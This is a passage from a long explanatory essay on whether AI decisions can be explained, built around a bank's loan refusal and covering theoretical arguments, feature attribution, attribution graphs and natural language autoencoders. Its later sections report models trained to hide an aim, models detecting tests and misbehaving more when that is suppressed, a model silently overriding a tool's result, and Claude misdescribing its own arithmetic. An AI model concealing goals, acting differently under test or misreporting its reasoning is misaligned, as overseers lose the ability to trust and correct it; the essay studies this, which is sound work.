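5. So any explanation simpler than the model must get at least one input wrong.

This argument is valid and follows almost directly from the definition of "shortest". It matters only if no short program computes the model, and a counting argument shows that most functions have no short program. Suppose a bank screens firms on four yes-or-no facts, such as whether they have ever missed a payment. There are 16 combinations of answers, and each can lead to "accept" or "refuse", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible screening rules. But there are only 2,047 programs of up to ten bits, so more than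 96 percent of the rules have no program that short, whatever programming language the bank uses.

A trained language model is not necessarily one of the functions without a short program. Training searches for regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. Nobody can check whether a given model has a short program, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The size of the model's file puts an upper limit on it, but there is no comparable lower limit. Suzuki and Wang admit that they rely on a hypothesis here. They point out that programs wrote text badly until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes text well. This is reasonable evidence that capable models are complex, but it is far from a proof.

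Even if the shortest program is very long, the theorem guarantees only that any shorter account is wrong on at least one input. That input might be a string of nonsense that no customer will ever type, or it might be the furniture maker's application. The theorem doesn't establish how often the shorter account errs or how serious the errors are. The hardest case is a rule that someone made by tossing a coin for each of a million applications, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. An account that records the first 900,000 results and gives "refuse" for the others is about 10 percent shorter and is wrong about 5 percent of the time. For a rule with some pattern in it, a far shorter account might be much more accurate.

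Rao defines a curve for how quickly the error falls as an explanation gets longer, and works out limits for some kinds of function. If a function changes smoothly, for example, one can explain it by cutting the range of each input into slices and giving one output for each resulting box. With ten slices per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and twenty inputs need 10²⁰, so systems with many inputs are hard to explain by listing cases. Some of these systems still have short explanations, since a simple formula with twenty inputs has only about twenty weights. Nobody knows the shape of the curve for any actual language model.

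Rao also stresses that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near one case. The bank's letter about the misread sales figure concerns a single application, so the compression argument gives no reason to doubt it, however complex the whole function is.

### A bound that includes performance

Suzuki and Wang extend the compression argument to systems that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models do. They describe a "quadrilemma": a system cannot combine a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand and complete faithfulness. Leaving out a constant and a small correction, their inequality is

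average surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answers.

The surprise of a right answer is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it, so a good model has low surprise. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that turns the question into the right answer. With a completely faithful explanation, someone could calculate the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right answer in about as many bits as its surprise. The explanation and the encoded answer would together form a program for the answer, so their combined length must be at least about the answer's complexity. If the answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and a surprise of 2,000, the explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits.

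That is only about 1,100 characters of plain English, which points to a weakness in the result. Any text is a description of itself, so an answer's complexity cannot be much greater than its length. For a letter that a person can read, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the letter. If the output is the single word "declined", the minimum length is close to zero. The inequality could matter more for image generators, whose outputs run to millions of bits. For language models, the case against a short and perfect explanation still depends on the unproven assumption that the function as a whole has no short program.

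Complete faithfulness is also a very strict requirement. Suzuki and Wang define it to mean that the probability of every output can be calculated from the explanation to any desired precision. If the model refuses an application 61.3 percent of the time and the explanation gives 61 percent, the explanation fails. Neither the furniture maker nor the bank's supervisor needs anything close to this precision. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing rules on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. This advice is sensible even if their inequality is weaker than it first appears.

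### Yampolskiy's two theses

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) defends two broader claims, mainly about future systems far more intelligent than people. The first, unexplainability, is that certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions, no one can completely understand a fully accurate explanation. He illustrates the argument for unexplainability with a network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant.

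1. The decision depends on all hundred facts and on the weights of the network.
2. An explanation that reports all of this is just a copy of the network, and it enlightens nobody.
3. An explanation that mentions only the one or two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.
4. So no explanation of the decision is both accurate and comprehensible.

The argument depends on treating an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. "The window broke because a ball hit it" is true even though it leaves out the thickness of the glass. An explanation that mentions two facts would be false if it included the claim that the others made no difference, or that the network would reach the same decision without them, but it needs neither claim. Whether "With the correct sales figure, the system would probably have approved you" is true doesn't depend on what the other facts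 contributed.

Yampolskiy concludes that explanations become less comprehensible as they become more accurate, and vice versa. The furniture maker's case is a counterexample. "The system mistook one quarter's sales for the whole year's" is more accurate than "your firm has not been trading long enough", and it is just as easy to understand. There may well be a trade-off once nobody can make an explanation more accurate without making it longer, but nothing suggests that the explanations people receive today are near that point.

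He also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. This is a real drawback, and it could be serious for systems with dangerous tasks. But a bank might accept slightly worse predictions to get reasons that its staff can check.

The case for incomprehensibility rests partly on an analogy with parents, who have to simplify when they tell a five-year-old where babies come from. A superintelligent system would face a wider gap in understanding when it spoke to adults. Yampolskiy suggests that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, a score nobody has ever reached. There is plausibly some limit to what people can understand, but it is higher for a group with tools than for one person, because people can divide up long arguments, write them down and use computers to check them. Nobody knows where the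 limit for such a group lies.

Yampolskiy also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, so some explanations could be too. And since Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof, Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the comparison with mathematics may not preserve the meaning of the decisions. Moreover, a proof that a decision was right does not explain why the system made it. The twelve moves show that the sacrifice was good without showing how the program found it. A model's output is always the result of a finite calculation, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from recording that calculation.

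Yampolskiy applies the conclusion to people as well. People cannot say how they recognise faces, and in experiments split-brain patients invent reasons for what they have done. This makes his thesis more consistent but less useful to the bank. If human loan officers fail the same standard, a language model's failure to meet it does not by itself show that the model is less fit for their work.

### Moving the target

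Several authors think that the dispute starts from the wrong idea of explanation. Kim's paper, whose title calls explainable AI "unexplainable", criticizes the explainable AI project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, rather than arguing that no one can understand the calculations. DARPA promised models that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI (quoted in Yampolskiy). Kim accuses the agency of saying that one kind of explanation is necessary and then presenting another under the same name, a fallacy he compares to one that Kant found in arguments about the soul. This warning is useful to both sides of the dispute, since a chart of important inputs does not show that users understand a system, and a theorem about perfect copies does not show that they can't.

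Pafla and colleagues think the mistake is to look for reasons inside the model. They argue that understanding arises as people use things together, much as a piece of wood and metal becomes a hammer for someone who knows how to drive nails. Researchers who look inside a language model build simplified substitutes for it, such as diagrams of "features" and "circuits". They may then mistake concepts they supplied themselves for the model's own. Such diagrams also wouldn't help the doctor in Pafla and colleagues' clinic example, who asks the chatbot what changing one test result would do and learns only that it "depends on the overall picture".

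On this view, explainability depends partly on how an organisation sets up a system. Pafla and colleagues criticise open-ended chat, but they allow that other designs could give people stable things to inspect and change. The same open-weight model might be unexplainable to clinic staff through a chat window and fairly explainable if it had to fill in a form whose entries determined the result. The account works less well for outsiders such as the furniture maker, who never uses the bank's system and so cannot come to understand it through use. Good controls can also hide a faulty mechanism. Researchers need experiments, not just reflection on how people use tools such as hammers, to find out whether their diagrams match anything in the model.

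Herrera and Calderón accept that some opacity will remain and ask how institutions should deal with it. They propose three stages. Designers first reduce accidental opacity through better documentation, clearer interfaces and better data. Developers and experts then set limits around the opacity they cannot remove, by stating the conditions under which the model is safe to use and checking it with approximate explanations. Finally, institutions rely on outside audits, human oversight and appeals where the system still cannot be understood. A system can return to an earlier stage after complaints or failures. Their example is a network that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Even its developers cannot interpret it, so the hospital restricts what it may do on its own, documents each diagnostic decision and lets patients consult a human expert.

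Their title goes further than this proposal requires, since a hospital can manage opacity well and still be better off without it. The proposal also depends on someone deciding correctly which opacity is irreducible, and the organisation that would have to pay for further research has an interest in calling it irreducible early. A bank could classify its model's opacity as "per se" when nobody has tried very hard to explain the model. Schliesser adds a more general worry. Governments and companies have long used records, specialists and audits to manage processes that no one person can survey, and these arrangements are hard to survey too. If a bank adds three committees to watch its model, the furniture maker may find the committees as opaque as the model. This is a reason to judge such arrangements by what they let people find out and correct.

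### What "unexplainable" can mean

Arguments that a system is unexplainable all rely on a standard for explanations, though the standard is rarely stated. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues adopt a definition on which an AI is explainable if it gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning "clear or easy to understand". This definition includes an audience but doesn't require the explanation to be true, so a clear but false account could satisfy it. It is more defensible to call a system unexplainable to an audience, by a given standard, if no account that the audience could follow would meet that standard. A description of the audience should include its time, training and tools, since an engineer can follow some accounts with a computer that she couldn't follow with only a pencil.

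The table applies this definition to the bank's model, on the assumption that it is large and that its parameters are public.

| Audience | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One person without a computer | Work out the exact probability of every output for every input | Very probably unexplainable, though nobody has proved it |
| Engineers with full access | Name the parts and steps that caused this refusal | Unexplained unless they have traced it; no theorem rules it out |
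| Supervisory authority | Know how often the system misreads sales figures, and for which firms | Explainable by testing many applications |
| Furniture maker | Learn which error to correct | Explained, once the bank has tested the sales figure |

While research methods are still improving, years of failed attempts to explain a model are only weak evidence that it is unexplainable. If the bank tells the furniture maker that its model is unexplainable, she can fairly ask what kind of explanation it means. The bank may be right that nobody can explain the model completely, but she asked only why the bank refused her loan.

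## How far the inner workings of a language model can be explained

Whether engineers can trace the steps behind the furniture maker's refusal depends on their methods, since no known theorem rules it out. Some methods score the input words by their influence on the output, some diagram steps inside the network, and others translate the model's activations into ordinary sentences. Any of these methods can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

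### Scoring the words of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its share in the output. The best-known scores use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The tool SHAP applies it to models, with the words of the input as the team. Let v(S) be the model's output when it receives only the words in the set S. If the input has n words, the score of word i is

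φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i joins the words in S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The score is therefore the average change that a word makes when someone adds the words one at a time, taken over every possible order.

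Suppose a model rates how favourable a phrase is, and someone wants to explain its rating of "not good". The model outputs 0 for no words, 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for both. The words can be added in two orders, and each word's score is the average change it makes to the output. "Good" raises the output from 0 to 1 when added first and lowers it from 0 to −1 when added second, so its score is 0. "Not" changes nothing when added first and lowers the output from 1 to −1 when added second, so its score is −1.

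In model A, the word "good" made a difference in both orders, but the two changes cancelled out, so its score is 0. Anyone who sees that score will probably think the word made no difference. The table compares model A with model B, which ignores "good" altogether.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for no words | 0 | 0 |
| Output for "good" | 1 | 0 |
| Output for "not" | 0 | −1 |
| Output for "not good" | −1 | −1 |
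| Score of "good" | 0 | 0 |
| Score of "not" | −1 | −1 |

The scores are identical, but the models respond differently to changes in the phrase. Deleting "not" raises A's rating from −1 to 1, but B's only to 0. Deleting "good" instead raises A's rating to 0 and leaves B's unchanged. A refused applicant would want to know how changes like these would affect her result, and she can't learn that from the scores.

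Blair Bilodeau and co-authors published a proof of a general result of this kind in 2024. It covers methods whose scores add up to the model's output, as Shapley scores do, and which treat sums of models consistently. For any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model would respond to a changed input. The researchers recommend settling on a definite question and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which can answer the question better than the scores do. The bank did this when it corrected the sales figure and ran the application again.

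The theorem still holds, but researchers have not abandoned feature attribution. One response is to score pairs of words as well as single words. In model A, the combined effect of "not" and "good" beyond their separate effects is −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2, an interaction that the single scores don't show. But an application of 300 words has 44,850 pairs, and the exact formula would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs of the model, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes requiring anyone who publishes an explanation to state which questions it should answer and how often its answers are wrong. Meanwhile, many researchers have turned from the inputs and outputs to the network itself.

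### From Dallas to Austin

To describe what happens inside a network, researchers need units that people can name. Many individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large set. These patterns are called features, though in feature attribution the word "features" refers to parts of the input. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If it is active on "Houston", "the Alamo" and "Lone Star", they might call it "Texas".

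Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* applies this approach to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could be combining the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

An attribution graph can help decide between these possibilities. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active on that prompt and the candidates for the next token. The number on each arrow shows how much one node directly added to another. Researchers delete the weakest arrows and merge similar features until the graph is readable. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates the "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that favour the names of capital cities. Together these features raise the score of "Austin". A direct path also runs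 from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

So far, the graph is only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features while the model was processing the same question, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The result supports the claim that the model used the state as an intermediate step, and it is much stronger evidence than the graph's plausibility.

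The graphs leave a good deal out. They describe a substitute for the model, in which the second network replaces parts of the original and "error" nodes stand for any activity the features fail to capture. They also take attention as given, so they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the attention mechanism moved it there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's technical paper behind the Dallas example, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers had tried. That figure is a success rate on prompts the researchers chose, most of them short, and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour they could explain. Each new prompt also needs a new graph.

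Researchers have since used the method on a problem closer to the bank's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. This early result and the tool's output both contributed to the final answer, but the early result contributed more. If a bank's model ignored a figure from the bank's database, engineers might use a graph like this to find out why.

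### Translating activations into sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes training, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method whose results anyone can read. The method uses three copies of a language model. The target is the copy being studied, and it stays unchanged. The verbaliser takes one activation from the target, which is a list of numbers from a single layer at a single token, and describes it in a few paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the original numbers.

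The training signal is the distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller distance, while the reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by having its errors corrected. The idea is that the reconstructor cannot recover anything the text leaves out, so a verbaliser with high rewards must be putting much of the activation's content into words. Researchers report the result on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, which produced scores between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

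This signal doesn't reward text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish even as the score rose. To check for a code, the researchers paraphrased the verbaliser's texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions worsened only slightly, though they should have become much worse if the information had been in the exact wording.

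They also tested whether the texts described anything that affected the output. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's text at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". This is decent evidence that the model was preparing a rhyme. The edit failed in the other half of the attempts, which suggests that the text or the reconstruction missed part of the mechanism.

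An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the question. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The texts helped them decide where to look, but the proof came from finding such examples in the training data.

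### What the audits found

Anthropic also tested whether the method could help expose a hidden aim. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study that described 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. The resulting model put chocolate in recipes and had dozens of other odd habits. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find their common cause.

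The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it used natural language autoencoders, even though it had no access to the data that had implanted the aim. Without the autoencoders it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed in most attempts, and it had some help that a real auditor would lack. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located a relevant feature there. When they trained it on a later layer, its texts mentioned some of the individual habits but not the aim behind them.

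The verbaliser's texts also indicated that the model sometimes registered a task as a test. They did so on 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of programming problems, but in under 1 percent of real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. In a simulation that gave the model a chance to delete important files, the figure was 16 percent, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

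To produce these percentages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took fifty random tokens from each response and had another model grade the verbaliser's text for each token. They counted a response if even one of the fifty texts referred to a test, so looking at more tokens would probably have raised the percentages. In one simulation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the measure found fewer signs of suspicion than the model had openly written, because the random tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare situations. It doesn't show how strongly a model "believes" that it is being tested. The comparison is fairly convincing, since the signs tended to become less frequent when researchers rewrote the test questions to look like ordinary requests.

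The verbaliser also invents details. One of its texts about the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Its claims about a passage's general theme are right more often than its claims about particular names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check against the input itself. Nobody has a comparable record of the model's reasoning. If the verbaliser wrote "seasonal business" about an application that never mentions seasons, the model might have inferred this from the accounts, or the verbaliser might have made it up. Anthropic reads the verbaliser's texts for broad themes and tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

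### What makes an explanation mechanistic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions that an explanation of a neural network must meet to count as mechanistic. It must be about the model itself, not the larger system around it. It must be "ontic", meaning that the parts it names really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions. It must follow the causes from input to output without gaps, and it must be possible for an experiment to show that it is false.

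They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to match a model. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. For example, a table that lists each American city with its state capital would be behaviourally faithful on questions about those capitals, since it would give "Austin" for Dallas, as Claude does. But the table has no step for Texas, so the California experiment would show that it doesn't correctly explain how Claude reaches the answer.

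Shapley scores are not mechanistic by these conditions because they don't identify anything inside the network. An attribution graph comes closest, although its error nodes are gaps in the causal chain. The verbaliser's text describes an activation at one point, but not its causes or effects. Researchers can use the text as evidence about a mechanism after editing it and seeing the output change, as they did with the rabbit.

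Limiting an explanation to the model itself can matter as much as the quality of the explanation. Suppose the bank's software copies the first number labelled "sales" from the furniture maker's accounts and passes only that to the model as the annual figure. If the number is not the annual figure, engineers could trace every step inside the network without finding the mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this limit and expect it to be most serious for systems that combine several models. They also accept that how precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring a model, while a guarantee of its behaviour would need a much more detailed one.

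Their account relies on two large assumptions. One is that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can approach more or less closely. The other, which they present as a conjecture, is that people can understand the general methods a network learns.

### Several explanations for one network

The first assumption is hard to test in a large model, but researchers can list every candidate explanation of a very small one. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with small networks trained on simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and several algorithms could match the same network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only the smallest ones that reproduce the behaviour.

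One reason is redundancy. Suppose the bank's model has two routes to a refusal, one that responds to low sales and another that responds to a short trading history, and either is enough. An engineer who disables everything except the sales route still gets a refusal, and so does a colleague who keeps only the trading-history route. Each has found a circuit that reproduces the decision. If they switch off either route by itself, the model still refuses, which might suggest that neither route matters. They would discover the redundancy only by switching off both.

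Redundancy complicates the test of a technical explanation, which is that removing a cause should make the outcome less likely. In a redundant network, a real cause can fail that test because something else takes its place. Researchers can try more varied interventions, including combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly and nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Redundancy also matters to the applicant. "Low sales led to the refusal" would be true of this model, but if she corrected the sales figure, the model would refuse her again because of her trading history.

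Different explanations can also fit because the evidence is too limited to tell them apart, as with the two models that give "not good" the same scores. Running both models on "good" by itself would help there, but more data of the same kind would not.

A defender of the single ideal explanation can accept all this, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim is about what is in the network, while the small-network experiments are about what researchers can establish from their evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that even someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. A researcher who finds one neat circuit should therefore look for others before calling it the mechanism.

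### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of spots, so some were bound to match by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

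*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model. It sets the model's parameters at random, so that the model has learned nothing, and then runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations correlate with whether a review is favourable, and a simple classifier trained on them predicts this better than chance. Someone who did not know that the parameters were random might conclude that BERT represents sentiment.

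A statistical correction removes the chance correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to deal with because the classifier detects real information. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input words, and words such as "awful" are a good guide to the verdict. This doesn't show that the network has learned that information or uses it. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also yield features that look meaningful when applied to untrained networks. Some methods that test explanations by intervention can fit random networks too, if they allow enough flexibility in matching the explanation to the activations.

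A fairly easy safeguard is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network and check whether the real network gives a clearly stronger result. If the real network beats all of 20 random copies, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent, which meets the usual scientific threshold. Anyone with a model's parameters can shuffle them to make these copies, whereas neuroscientists cannot make random copies of a brain. The test catches explanations that would have appeared whatever the network had learned, but it does not settle which of several good explanations is right.

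### Full understanding or useful tools

Difficulties like these have contributed to a dispute about what the field should aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on them. The team had concentrated on sparse autoencoders but, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, changed direction after trying to use them in practice. Anthropic's audit of the chocolate-loving model supports this change, since sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor in any version of the test.

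The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates the new approach with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's existing safety tests, with a rate of 0 percent, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being under test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers did not need a full account of the network to discover that the original score was misleading.

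Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and these need to be explained. Another is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as more of the work happens inside the network, which makes it more urgent to build and test monitors that inspect the model's activations directly.

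Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on interpreting the network's own parts too early. Researchers adopted artificial features because they believed in *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Their most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition is common, researchers can't interpret the neurons directly and must first use a second network to separate the concepts.

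Cammarata argues that this evidence has a more ordinary explanation. When researchers first studied the image model, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. He retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and judges 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks many of the neurons that still seem to respond to unrelated things branched out in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

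His estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, in which the positive and negative sides of each neuron are treated separately and called poles. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weaker activity is examined.

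These results have attracted both interest and doubt. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the head of OpenAI took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while his company was discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) finds the research well thought through and expects at least some of it to carry over to other models. But nobody outside the major laboratories can check whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had seen before. A label based on the texts that activate a neuron may not predict what the neuron will do on an unfamiliar text.

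Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model increases its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, according to a summary by testingthewaters. This suggests that an explanation could usually ignore most neurons. However, the figure is an average over a lot of text, and a particular refusal might depend on some of the weak activations.

This conflicts with the view of Ayonrinde and Jaburi that the units of explanation are generally not neurons and that researchers have to discover them indirectly, as physicists discovered subatomic particles. An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers would label neurons using one set of texts, predict what happens when they switch those neurons off on a very different set, and compare the results with predictions based on artificial features. They would also repeat the procedure on a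 randomised network.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the 2 to 4 percent of poles that nobody understands number between 65,000 and 130,000. Even if people understood those, they would still have to work out how the neurons combined on a given occasion. The laboratories changed their aim because of what they think will be useful soon, so the change is only weak evidence about what researchers could eventually explain.

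### Tracing the furniture maker's refusal

Suppose the bank uses an open-weight model and hires engineers to investigate the furniture maker's case. An attribution graph might show features for "annual sales" responding to the figure of 160,000, which is for one quarter. The engineers could then swap in features for "quarterly sales". If the refusal disappeared, this would be strong evidence that the network had misread the figure, and it might help them prevent the same mistake in other cases. The applicant would learn little from this, because the bank's forty runs have already shown her which figure to correct. The investigation might also fail, since an application several pages long is much harder to trace than a one-line question about Dallas.

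The loan officer is unlikely to use a graph, but he could read a verbaliser's text next to each draft. The text might include invented details, and he could check the sales figure more quickly and reliably by comparing it with the accounts. The texts could be more useful for sorting many drafts. If drafts whose texts mention a missing or confusing figure turned out to contain errors more often, the bank could send him those drafts first. It would need to measure this on past cases before relying on it.

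The supervisor may have the most to gain, because some of its questions are hard to answer from outputs alone. It can send a bank's system thousands of paired applications that differ only in the neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but such pairs look artificial. If the model detects the test and responds differently, equal treatment in the test is poor evidence of equal treatment in practice. Checking the activations could show that the model detected the test, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

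A clean result would be much weaker evidence. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit would detect such an aim 15 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the supervisor's estimate should fall only to about 8.6 percent.

All of these methods require access to the model's activations. Some banks are already interested. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI through its activations. But a bank that sends its applications to a provider's servers and gets only text back cannot run these methods itself, though it can still change the sales figure in an application and compare the model's answers.

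## Whether a model can explain itself

Instead of hiring engineers, the bank could ask the model why it refused the furniture maker a loan. Within seconds it would have a fluent paragraph, probably about weak cash flow. Such a self-explanation is cheap, anyone can read it, and it requires no access to the model's activations. But a model trained on human writing would give reasons that sound like a loan officer's whether or not they had anything to do with the refusal.

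### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar holds that a language model's account of its own output is never a real explanation of that output. His argument has four steps.

1. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text.
2. To explain the output truly, this text would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced it.
3. The model has no access to that information while it writes.
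4. So the text cannot reflect how the output came about.

Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference. He grants that this may improve the answer, but says the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism.

A model's explanation of itself is further output, but it can also be a report if its content depends in the right way on what happened. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN's reply was output too, and it was reliable because the program built it from a record of its goals.

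The second step is too demanding if it requires an explanation to mention parameters or activations. "I took 160,000 as the annual sales figure" describes a process without mentioning either. Sarkar himself notes that people rarely mention neurons when they explain what they did, and that their explanations usually work well enough. On a more generous reading, the text only has to depend on what happened inside the network, and whether the argument succeeds then depends on the third step.

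Sarkar is right about the training data, because a model keeps no record of which texts shaped its treatment of collateral, but he is wrong about the activations. While a model writes, the software stores some of the numbers computed at each token, and the attention mechanism uses them for every later token. If the loan officer asks "why?" in the same conversation, numbers from when the model wrote "declined" are still available. Even if the software has deleted them, running the same text through the same parameters reproduces them almost exactly.

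A model explaining its decision has limited access to the computation behind it. Each layer can draw only on what the same layer received at earlier positions, so a result that appeared late in the network can enter the explanation only at a late layer, with little processing left. The random draw that picked a token leaves no trace except the token. If a bank uses one model to decide and another to write the letter explaining the decision, the second model has none of the activations behind it.

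Sarkar's claim that a faithful self-explanation is "theoretically impossible" is therefore too strong. However, a model can have access to information without using it. Ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble what people write or that please a rater, without checking them against the model's activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use the access they have.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

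When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the memorized sum of 6 and 9 to find the last digit, activating a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one.

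The reply's arithmetic is correct, and a pupil could use it to check the sum, but it is a false account of what the network did. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but has to learn to do sums directly, without such examples to copy. If so, the explanation and the calculation come from different parts of its training, and neither part ensures that they agree.

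This is one sum in one model, and the tracing method misses part of the computation, so it might have missed a carrying step. But Claude wrote nothing down between the question and the answer, so it had no working to look back at.

### Reasoning written before the answer

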